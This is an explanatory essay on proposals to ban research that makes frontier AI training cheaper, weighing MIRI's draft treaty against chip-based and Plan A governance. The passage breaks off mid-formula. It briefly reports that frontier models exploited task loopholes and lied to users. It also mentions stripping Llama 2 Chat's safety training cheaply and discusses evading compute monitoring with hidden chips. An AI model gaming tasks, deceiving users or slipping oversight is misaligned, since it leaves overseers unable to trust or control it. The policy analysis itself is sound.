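# Should research that makes frontier AI cheap to train be taboo, like nuclear weapons know-how?

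## What it costs to train a frontier model, and what makes it cheaper

Training an AI system of a given ability takes less computing power each year. Some AI safety researchers fear that the research behind this trend will one day make it cheap to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They want governments to ban this research and their colleagues to shun it as they would shun research on making nuclear weapons cheaper. Whether they are right depends partly on what training costs now and why the cost of reaching a given ability is falling.

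### Training compute and its price

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its core is a long list of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input text into an output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. An automated process sets the weights in two stages.

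The first stage is pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training process adjusts the weights slightly to make those predictions more accurate. Engineers track progress with a number called the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

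Both stages consist of arithmetic done on specialized chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

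Most companies keep such figures secret, so many published ones are outside estimates, which can be far from the true values. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He said outsiders had generally guessed higher, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

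The compute cost of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP one chip performs in an hour, multiplied by the price of a chip-hour. Nvidia's H100, for some years the standard AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at full speed. Real runs get perhaps half of that, or about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP then needs about 5.6 million chip-hours, which is a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $11 million. Older chips, idle hardware or higher rents would raise the cost. Scher and colleagues price runs in much the same way, using October 2025 rents for a newer Nvidia chip and also assuming half of full speed.

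That cost covers only the final run. Developers run many experiments first, most of which never turn into a product. Epoch AI compared three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing at all three. A company that learns from others what works should be able to skip some of the experiments. MiniMax's accounts fit that idea and Z.ai's do not, so the evidence is thin. If the idea is right, a published method saves a follower money on both the final run and the failed experiments it can skip.

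### Four ways to get the same ability for less

Pilz and colleagues describe the path from money to ability as two conversions. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget of *b* operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware:

b = f_h(i)

The budget then buys performance *p*, such as accuracy on a test, at a rate that depends on the algorithms:

p = f_a(b)

Combining the two functions gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), so improving either one makes a given performance cheaper to reach. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

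Better chips provide more computation per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Some of the longer-run gain comes from chips that calculate with less precise numbers, which Pilz and colleagues credit with up to a tenfold improvement.

Better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed to reach a given result. Barnett (2025), of MIRI, calls the development of such algorithms "algorithmic progress". The best-known example is the switch from older language networks, which read a sentence one word after another, to the transformer, which processes the words in parallel. Researchers often express the gain as "effective compute", which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a new method triples efficiency, a training run of 10^25 FLOP gives the result that would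 have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method.

Better data also makes training cheaper, perhaps by more than the term "algorithmic progress" suggests. Developers now filter web text heavily, adjust the mix of subjects, and add synthetic text that other models write for training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the measured savings may come from such improvements in data, and calls the term "a bit of a misnomer". In its broad sense, the term covers improvements in both algorithms and data.

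The last way to make training cheaper is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT using about 3% of the compute. The saving goes to whoever trains the second model, since someone had to train BERT first.

Researchers disagree about how fast all this lowers the compute needed for a given ability. Estimates range from about threefold a year to as much as sixtyfold in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

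The proposal to forbid such research would cover most of these ways to cut training costs. Its best-known statement is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The book's website includes a draft treaty, and *Article VIII* lists the research that governments would have to monitor or ban: more efficient methods for making frontier models, training methods that work across scattered computers or on consumer hardware, the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The article doesn't name data or distillation, but its wording on methods and efficiency looks broad enough to include both.

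Consumer hardware gets its own mention for a practical reason. Scher and colleagues think governments can verify limits on training because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. If ordinary computers were enough, the measures to prevent superintelligence "would need to become onerous, and would fail more quickly", as the same website has it in *Why a research ban?*

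### Why the record run gets more expensive all the same

None of this has made frontier training cheap. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly up to $100 million in 2023, in the figures that Pilz and colleagues collected. Epoch AI's trend figures show the compute for frontier language models growing about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold. Better chips account for most of the difference: 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2. (The periods do not quite match, so this is only a rough check.)

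Other cost series rise more slowly. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that costs grew two- to threefold a year over eight years, and projected runs costing over a billion dollars by 2027. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, which is closer to a doubling each year.

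The record rises because the richest developers put the savings into a better model and spend as much as before or more. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of each efficiency gain. The access effect is that a given ability costs less, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys more ability, so the biggest spenders get abilities that nobody had before.

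To see how the two work together, suppose there are five levels of ability, A to E. Each level costs ten times as much to train as the one before, and the cost of every level falls by 90% every two years.

| Level | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| B | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| C | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
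| E | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |

A large company has $1 billion for a training run, a smaller firm $10 million and a university group $100,000. In year 0 the company can train level D, the firm level B, and the group nothing on the list. By year 4 the firm can train level D and the group level B (the access effect). The company reaches level E in year 2 and has moved beyond it by year 4 (the performance effect), so it stays two levels ahead of the firm. If the company raises its budget to $10 billion in year 2, the record run costs ten times as much as it did in year 0, even though the cost of training level D has fallen to a tenth over the same two years.

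Pilz and colleagues discuss several factors that complicate this picture. Large developers have raised their budgets much faster than others, which widens their lead. They have also stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. A saving that stays inside one company does little to widen access until employees change jobs, the method leaks, or someone else has the same idea. Ceilings on performance narrow the lead. Once a model reads handwritten digits almost perfectly, for example, spending more barely improves it, and smaller developers catch up.

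A lasting lead for the richest developers helps somewhat if they can use it for defense, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before anyone can exploit them with weaker models. It helps much less where attack is easier than defense, which Pilz and colleagues think may be true of biotechnology. People who want the research forbidden see superintelligence as the extreme case, because if level D in the table were enough to end human control, it would not help that another developer had reached level E.

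### Cheap to train and cheap to use

Most news about falling AI prices is about the cost of running a finished model, not training one. A company pays a large sum once to train each model, then a small amount each time a user asks it a question. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of computing is plummeting but usage is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The same chips can both train and run models, so a company's total spending is a poor guide to the cost of either.

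Training costs and running costs can move in opposite directions. A developer may spend more on training a small model for much longer than its size calls for, so that each answer costs less to produce. A model that writes out long reasoning before it answers costs more to run, whatever it cost to train.

The difference between training cost and running cost matters for control because a finished model can be copied. When Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone with suitable hardware could use the model for only the cost of running it, and Pilz and colleagues point out that such a release cannot be undone. A taboo on cheaper training would not affect weights already released. Cheap training, however, lets people build a model that no company chose to release. Article VIII covers both costs, since it also applies to improvements in how efficiently people deploy and use AI.

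### Three positions

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI would ban research that makes superintelligence cheaper to build, and hope that people would come to see it as shameful as well as illegal. Scher and colleagues pair that ban with a cap on training compute, because better algorithms would otherwise let permitted training runs produce increasingly capable models. Others think governments should control chips and finished models rather than ideas. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, comes close to this view. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the proposal would let companies keep researching algorithms but require them to publish what they find, and a consortium would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use. A third group thinks training costs should keep falling. Some of them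 are accelerationists, who dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, as Semafor reports of Plan A's critics. Others object on more practical grounds that companies answerable to shareholders will not give up such large savings just because researchers ask them to.

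## The case for forbidding research that makes superintelligence cheap to build

Yudkowsky and Soares take no pleasure in proposing a research ban. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they call the need for one "very bad news, and not what we wish were true". Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They defend it anyway because they think a halt to superintelligence would fall apart without it. The argument has four premises:

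1. Superintelligence built with anything like present methods may kill everyone.
2. Governments can police a halt only while building superintelligence takes large, visible clusters of chips.
3. Research that makes training cheaper removes that condition.
4. Nobody can take back an idea after publication.

If all four hold, governments have to stop the research itself, before its results come out.

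### Why a halt depends on expensive training

The fear of extinction starts from the fact that training, not a programmer, sets a model's weights. Researchers can sometimes link features of those weights to particular inputs or outputs, but they don't understand most of what happens inside a model. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can therefore adjust a model by hand to give it a chosen goal. They point out that developers have failed at easier tasks. As of 2025, users could still trick frontier models into producing material that developers had tried to block, and models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users. A superintelligent system with goals that nobody chose might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

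Scher and colleagues offer this as a reason to doubt that things will go well, not as a full proof, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. MIRI's *Summary* of their agreement goes further and calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

A halt would have to hold in every country, perhaps for decades, among governments that don't trust each other. Each would want assurance that nobody else was secretly training a forbidden model. That assurance is possible if training requires a large cluster of chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but that clusters equivalent to fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. Reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model would shrink the cluster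 that inspectors have to find.

### How many people a ban would deter

Yudkowsky and Soares call research into more powerful and efficient algorithms "a lethal poison for humanity". They say a single 2017 paper, which introduced the transformer, set off the boom in language models by making it practical to train useful ones on specialized commercial chips. Another such advance, they warn, might make dangerous training practical on home computers. They don't know how many more breakthroughs it would take before AI can do AI research and build smarter AI, but it could be one or it could be five.

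They accept that no law can stop a scientist from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some people might set up underground networks to share results. But they think making it illegal to publish clever new algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". Police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest, who would also lose most of the academic funding such work gets now.

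Yudkowsky and Soares compare an underground AI researcher to someone who tries to enrich uranium in a garage. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb. The authorities treat anyone who does this as a real danger, and hardly anyone tries. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI research to slow a lot if it were illegal, more if people widely understood it as liable to kill them, and "immensely" if governments pursued underground researchers with the same conviction.

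The 99.9% figure is a guess, and its practical effect depends on how many people could do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have a research staff of around 5,000, that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. If one in a thousand continued the research, that would leave 5 people from the companies, 70 from the conferences, or 10,000 out of ten million people with basic knowledge.

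Five people without salaries, chips or colleagues would probably get very little done, but ten thousand might make significant progress, especially if a single paper can matter as much as the one in 2017 did. So the ban works better if progress comes from large, well-funded teams than if the next breakthrough needs only a good idea and a small experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about the second possibility.

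### Declining to do the research

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, gave a more optimistic version of the argument in 2026. Habryka was answering the claim that people will eventually be able to train superintelligence on a laptop unless governments sharply curtail freedom. Habryka argued that this holds only if the research continues. If better chips or algorithms are about to let individuals train dangerous AI, society can simply choose not to develop them.

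Habryka says society has already done this with nuclear weapons, and credits the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, with heavily curtailing research into cheaper and more efficient weapons. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic research on lasers that might one day make uranium enrichment cheap appears to be legal everywhere.

Habryka imagines a fairly light regime in which most computer scientists would never hear from the authorities, but someone about to release a paper on how to double training efficiency would get a visit. Powerful AI chips would run only approved code, much as iPhones and game consoles do now. Habryka is about 85% confident that curbing large industrial investment would be enough, because independent researchers are unlikely to reach superintelligence any time soon without that investment.

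Others in the discussion doubted this, arguing that researchers can test many efficiency ideas on small amounts of compute, so a government would have to suppress the work of individuals as well as companies. Habryka agreed that some suppression of research or publishing would be necessary, and that a sudden jump in efficiency could justify much harsher measures. The disagreement is partly about where progress comes from. A ban that mainly stops corporate spending will do little to reassure someone who expects theory alone to produce a much cheaper method.

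Habryka claims only that a halt could last for a very long time without an Orwellian state, as long as people kept wanting the halt. Habryka does not predict that any of this will happen, and by default expects little stigma around AI development, and therefore plenty of money for it and little regulation.

### What the draft agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues turned the case into treaty text in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and a new technical body would run the system day to day. The agreement starts with two compute thresholds, which are legal limits on the size of a training run:

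| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute as the upper threshold allows. GPT-4 took more than ten times the threshold, and Grok 4 about 500 times. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new general-purpose model at those scales. The technical body could make exceptions, for instance for self-driving cars or medical technology.

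A developer planning a training run between the two thresholds would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data, and estimate the total FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

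A limit on hardware backs up the limit on training. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the number so that a small cluster would be nearly useless for cheating. Running at half of full speed, with low-precision arithmetic that doubles an H100's output, 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

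Article VIII then covers restricted research, meaning research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification. Its four categories overlap heavily with the list on the book's website: training methods, training across scattered computers, chip manufacture and chip design. But better training methods count only if they would significantly advance general-purpose AI toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs. The restrictions also cover methods designed to evade the compute thresholds.

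The draft's definition of the methods behind frontier models includes algorithms and the ways developers select and generate training data. It excludes techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as better prompting.

A word like "dramatically" would leave it unclear how much research is still allowed. Twelve monthly improvements of just under 10% each add up to a threefold saving over a year, though none looks dramatic alone. In their notes to the article, Scher and colleagues take the stricter view that a ban has to cover any research that might make training more efficient. The final text would have to specify whether small improvements are covered, since a ban on only large ones would not stop the steady decline in costs.

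The technical body would sort restricted research into two tiers. Scientists could continue "controlled" research, but their government would have to monitor it and make it available for international review. "Prohibited" research would have to stop, and countries could not allow anyone to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the boundaries immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

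The draft would allow and encourage work on specific applications, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks.

Each country would set its own penalties, in proportion to the offense and strong enough to deter it. The draft gives no prison terms or fines, though Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe. They cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which Americans could face fines and imprisonment for disclosing nuclear secrets, and suggest that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A scientist who stumbled on a forbidden result could report it through a secure channel. To catch deliberate violations, governments would use methods such as interviewing researchers and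 protecting whistleblowers.

Under MIRI's proposal, countries that tried to build superintelligence would face trade restrictions, visa bans and, if all else failed, targeted cyber or military action.

The list of approved techniques may discourage research into cheaper training as much as the penalties do. A company that discovered a cheaper method could not lawfully use it in any run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body approved it, so companies would have much less reason to look for one.

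### Why limits on compute would not be enough

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for adding research restrictions to the limits on training and chips. One is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. They use an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year, so the largest cluster that governments can safely ignore shrinks at the same rate. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible, and think it would be wrong even if it were.

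The table gives a rough estimate of how quickly the agreement would weaken if research continued. It uses their threefold rate and the sixtyfold rate at the top of the published range.

| What becomes possible | At 3× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 does the work of today's 16 | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| A run of 10^22 FLOP matches today's run of 10^24 | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| A run of 10^22 FLOP matches today's run of 10^26 | 8.4 years | 2.2 years |

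Anthropic said, according to IT之家, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. On these numbers, in two to eight and a half years someone could train a matching model on 16 chips in a week, without anyone's permission. This assumes that the rate stays constant and that compute savings found in large runs also work in small ones, neither of which is certain.

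The second reason is that progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If compute needs fell steadily, governments could see the agreement weakening and lower the thresholds in time, but a sudden drop might come with little warning.

The third is that a different kind of AI might replace today's neural networks and need far less compute. The draft therefore covers research in every kind of AI. A treaty limited to machine learning would encourage researchers to look for methods it didn't cover. Scher and colleagues also note that current AI systems learn much less from a given amount of data than people do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

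The risk of sudden jumps and new kinds of AI is the hardest part of the case to rebut, because nobody can measure it in advance. A ban would also be hardest to enforce here because, as Scher and colleagues admit, work on an alternative kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

### Why waiting is risky

Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government that waits for clear evidence of danger before restricting research may lose the option to restrict it. The paper lists fifteen developments that could stop governments from restraining AI later, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. It rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible and losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. Continued algorithmic progress gets the worst rating, "almost impossible", as do new kinds of AI and the creation or release of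 a catastrophically dangerous model.

These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but the one for algorithms is easy to understand. Inspectors can search a building and seize its chips, but they can't remove a training method from the memory of everyone who has read about it. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Waiting to act until someone has trained a dangerous model would be worse, because a model is much easier to run than to train. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The developer could promise to delete the model but could not prove to other governments that no copy remained. If the model could do AI research, it might find more efficient algorithms while running on a small cluster, and rules aimed at human researchers would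 do far less to stop it.

Barnett's advice for now is much milder than this argument might suggest. Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor chip use, follow what AI can do, and talk to each other, but doesn't recommend restricting algorithmic research now. Barnett chose measures with relatively small downsides, and they would make a later halt easier to enforce. But they would do little to slow algorithmic progress, one of the changes that Barnett considers hardest to undo.

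### What the bills in Congress would cover

No government has adopted the draft agreement, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which is a lower bar than MIRI's. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

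The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, also lists the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

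These provisions apply to AI systems, while Article VIII applies to knowledge about how to make them. A professor who published a way to train models with half the compute would not be building or deploying a banned system. The bill might still affect such work indirectly. A pause on advanced AI development could stop the large experiments that show whether a method works at scale, depending on how regulators interpreted it. Researchers would also lose access to AI systems that could automate their work.

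Casar's narrower proposal is a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Casar called it a priority for the next Congress in November 2026 and hoped it might win some Republican support. Representative Ro Khanna is planning a broader bill that includes a temporary ban on "recursive AI", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). As described, both proposals are about AI that improves AI, so human researchers could probably keep looking for cheaper training methods.

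They could nonetheless slow the fall in training costs if AI does a large share of the research. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A ban on recursive self-improvement would remove some of that speed, but people could still publish whatever they found without AI.

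### What has to be true for the argument to work

The research ban and the compute limits depend on each other. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year. If better algorithms also triple what each operation can achieve every year, the leading companies' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. Without any algorithmic progress it would still grow fivefold, so the companies would need about 20 months to make the progress they now make in a year. A taboo on this research would therefore delay the richest developers but not stop them, unless governments also capped their training runs.

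The ban also has to cover nearly the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

A ban would also have to come early enough. It would leave everyone with the methods already published, so those methods must not be enough to build something catastrophic on a small cluster. Scher and colleagues thought that was still true in 2025, but said the technical situation could get worse if governments delayed. A ban also requires that people still do most of the research. Sanders and Casar said in September 2026 that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, interviewing scientists and threatening them with prison will address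 less of the problem each year.

Above all, the danger has to be large enough to outweigh the harms of a ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put the chance lower. Even a belief in serious danger doesn't settle the matter. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds frontier models even though he has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

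Other critics object to acting on a forecast at all. Reason, for example, complains that the Sanders and Casar bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for any harm they have done. An agreement with China would need President Trump's cooperation, but the day before the bill came out he said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call.

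## The case for controlling chips and model releases instead of ideas

Many people who want governments to restrain AI would control the hardware and leave research alone. Inspectors can find and count chips, whereas anyone who has read about a training method can use it and pass it on. They think governments should watch large computing clusters, guard the most capable models, and accept that knowledge of how to build them will spread.

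### Why chips are easier to control

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave this argument its standard form. They rated the inputs to AI development, and the trained model that results, on four properties that make something easier to govern:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
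| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large clusters are hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of power. The buildings that house them can cover several football fields, and Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. But a government could bury a data center or put it inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph doesn't show what the chips are computing. One remedy is to require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report very large jobs.

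Chips are also easy to withhold. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two people can't use the same computing capacity at the same time. Any number of people can use a published algorithm at once, and they can keep sharing copies after the original disappears from the web. Sastry and colleagues point to the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. They also worry that secrecy rules would mostly hold back people who obey the law, while criminals and foreign rivals carried on. They think civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of thought rightly limit how far governments can control researchers directly.

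The small number of suppliers makes enforcement simpler, because rules that bind a few companies can reach nearly every buyer. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data center AI chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to national security. It compares chips to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs. To keep chips away from terrorists and small rogue states, it proposes that governments track shipments, require chips that can report their location, and verify that owners decommission old ones. It relies on the threat of sabotage to deter great powers, arguing that a government racing toward superintelligence should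 expect its rivals to attack the project, probably by hacking.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would work. Armed forces want some of the AI abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This objection is weaker against the later draft by Scher and colleagues, which includes inspections and penalties. But inspections work much better on buildings full of chips than on research, so the objection still favors controlling hardware rather than ideas.

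### Guarding finished models

Chip controls are less effective for models that already exist, because running one copy takes so few chips that inspectors could easily miss it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulating how people use AI isn't enough and that governments also have to oversee its development, because they can't control a model's weights once they have been stolen or publicly released.

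Safety training offers little protection once a model's weights are released. Sastry and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used $200 and a single chip to remove the safeguards from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. The altered model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want developers to protect the weights of their most advanced models from hackers and disloyal employees. For models that the public uses through a company's own service, they want checks like those of DNA synthesis firms, which screen orders for known pathogens. These measures don't require anyone to stop studying how to train models more cheaply, but a developer could no longer treat publishing the weights of a very capable model as a purely commercial choice.

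### Plan A and its time limit

The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, what could happen if the United States made good decisions. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

The United States and China would agree on rules that work even if each expects the other to cheat. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, then trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centers. The AI Futures Project estimates that this tracing would find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips would go into licensed data centers, where each country's auditors could check what the other was doing. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready.

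Companies would keep training and selling AI under a limit on ability that both countries would raise at the same rate. The limit would stop rising in the mid-2030s, when systems were about as capable as the most brilliant people. Those systems would work on making superintelligence safe, and in the scenario, work on building it starts in 2040.

The blog post *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that Plan A would make companies publish their research on algorithms because a company gains less by taking reckless risks to find a new method first if every method becomes public. Publication also seems safe as long as auditors watch every cluster large enough to exploit the results. A consortium could still forbid the use of particular algorithms, so Plan A does restrict ideas when someone wants to run them.

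The arrangement can't last forever, and Alexander gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. Treaties break down. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country might also train a dangerous military AI on the 1.5% of its chips that nobody found, though the AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. Chips and algorithms also keep improving. Alexander writes that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, such deals become impossible because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

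How much the hidden chips can do depends on how fast algorithms improve. These chips amount to one sixty-seventh of a country's stock. If algorithms cut compute needs threefold a year, the hidden chips could do after 3.8 years what the whole stock could do at the start. At sixtyfold a year, it would take about one year. The estimate of more than a decade could still be right, because nobody has yet built superintelligence even with all the chips in the world. But if every new method were published, the hidden project could use it without having to discover it.

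Alexander acknowledges that slowing algorithmic progress would allow more time, and thinks there are some easy ways to do it. Stopping it entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of the economy, so Plan A is meant to finish before cheap training becomes a problem.

The time limit came up again in December 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year had used less compute than outsiders thought. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) asked whether unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous. One commenter suggested that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so the pause would have to be shorter. Another, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed, pointing out that Anthropic's strongest models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. If Claude Fable 5, one of those models, took 3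 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods save a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26. That is three months' work for about 26,000 H100s running at half of full speed, which would be hard to hide.

Plan A may also become less stable the longer it works. Forethought points out that companies would keep discovering methods the consortium forbids them to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could apply all of them almost at once, and might have superintelligence within a week. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough chips to try. A ban on the research itself would leave a cheater with fewer methods to use. This seems to me the strongest argument for adding at least some research restrictions to such a plan.

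### Limits on ability instead of compute

Plan A's ceiling applies to what a model can do, and by late 2026 the large AI companies were discussing similar limits. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together, but KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that this left open how to measure the pace.

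OpenAI's chief scientist offered an answer in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using pretraining loss, the measure of how well a raw model predicts text. To calculate it, a developer gives the model text that it didn't see in training and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. The loss over *N* pieces is:

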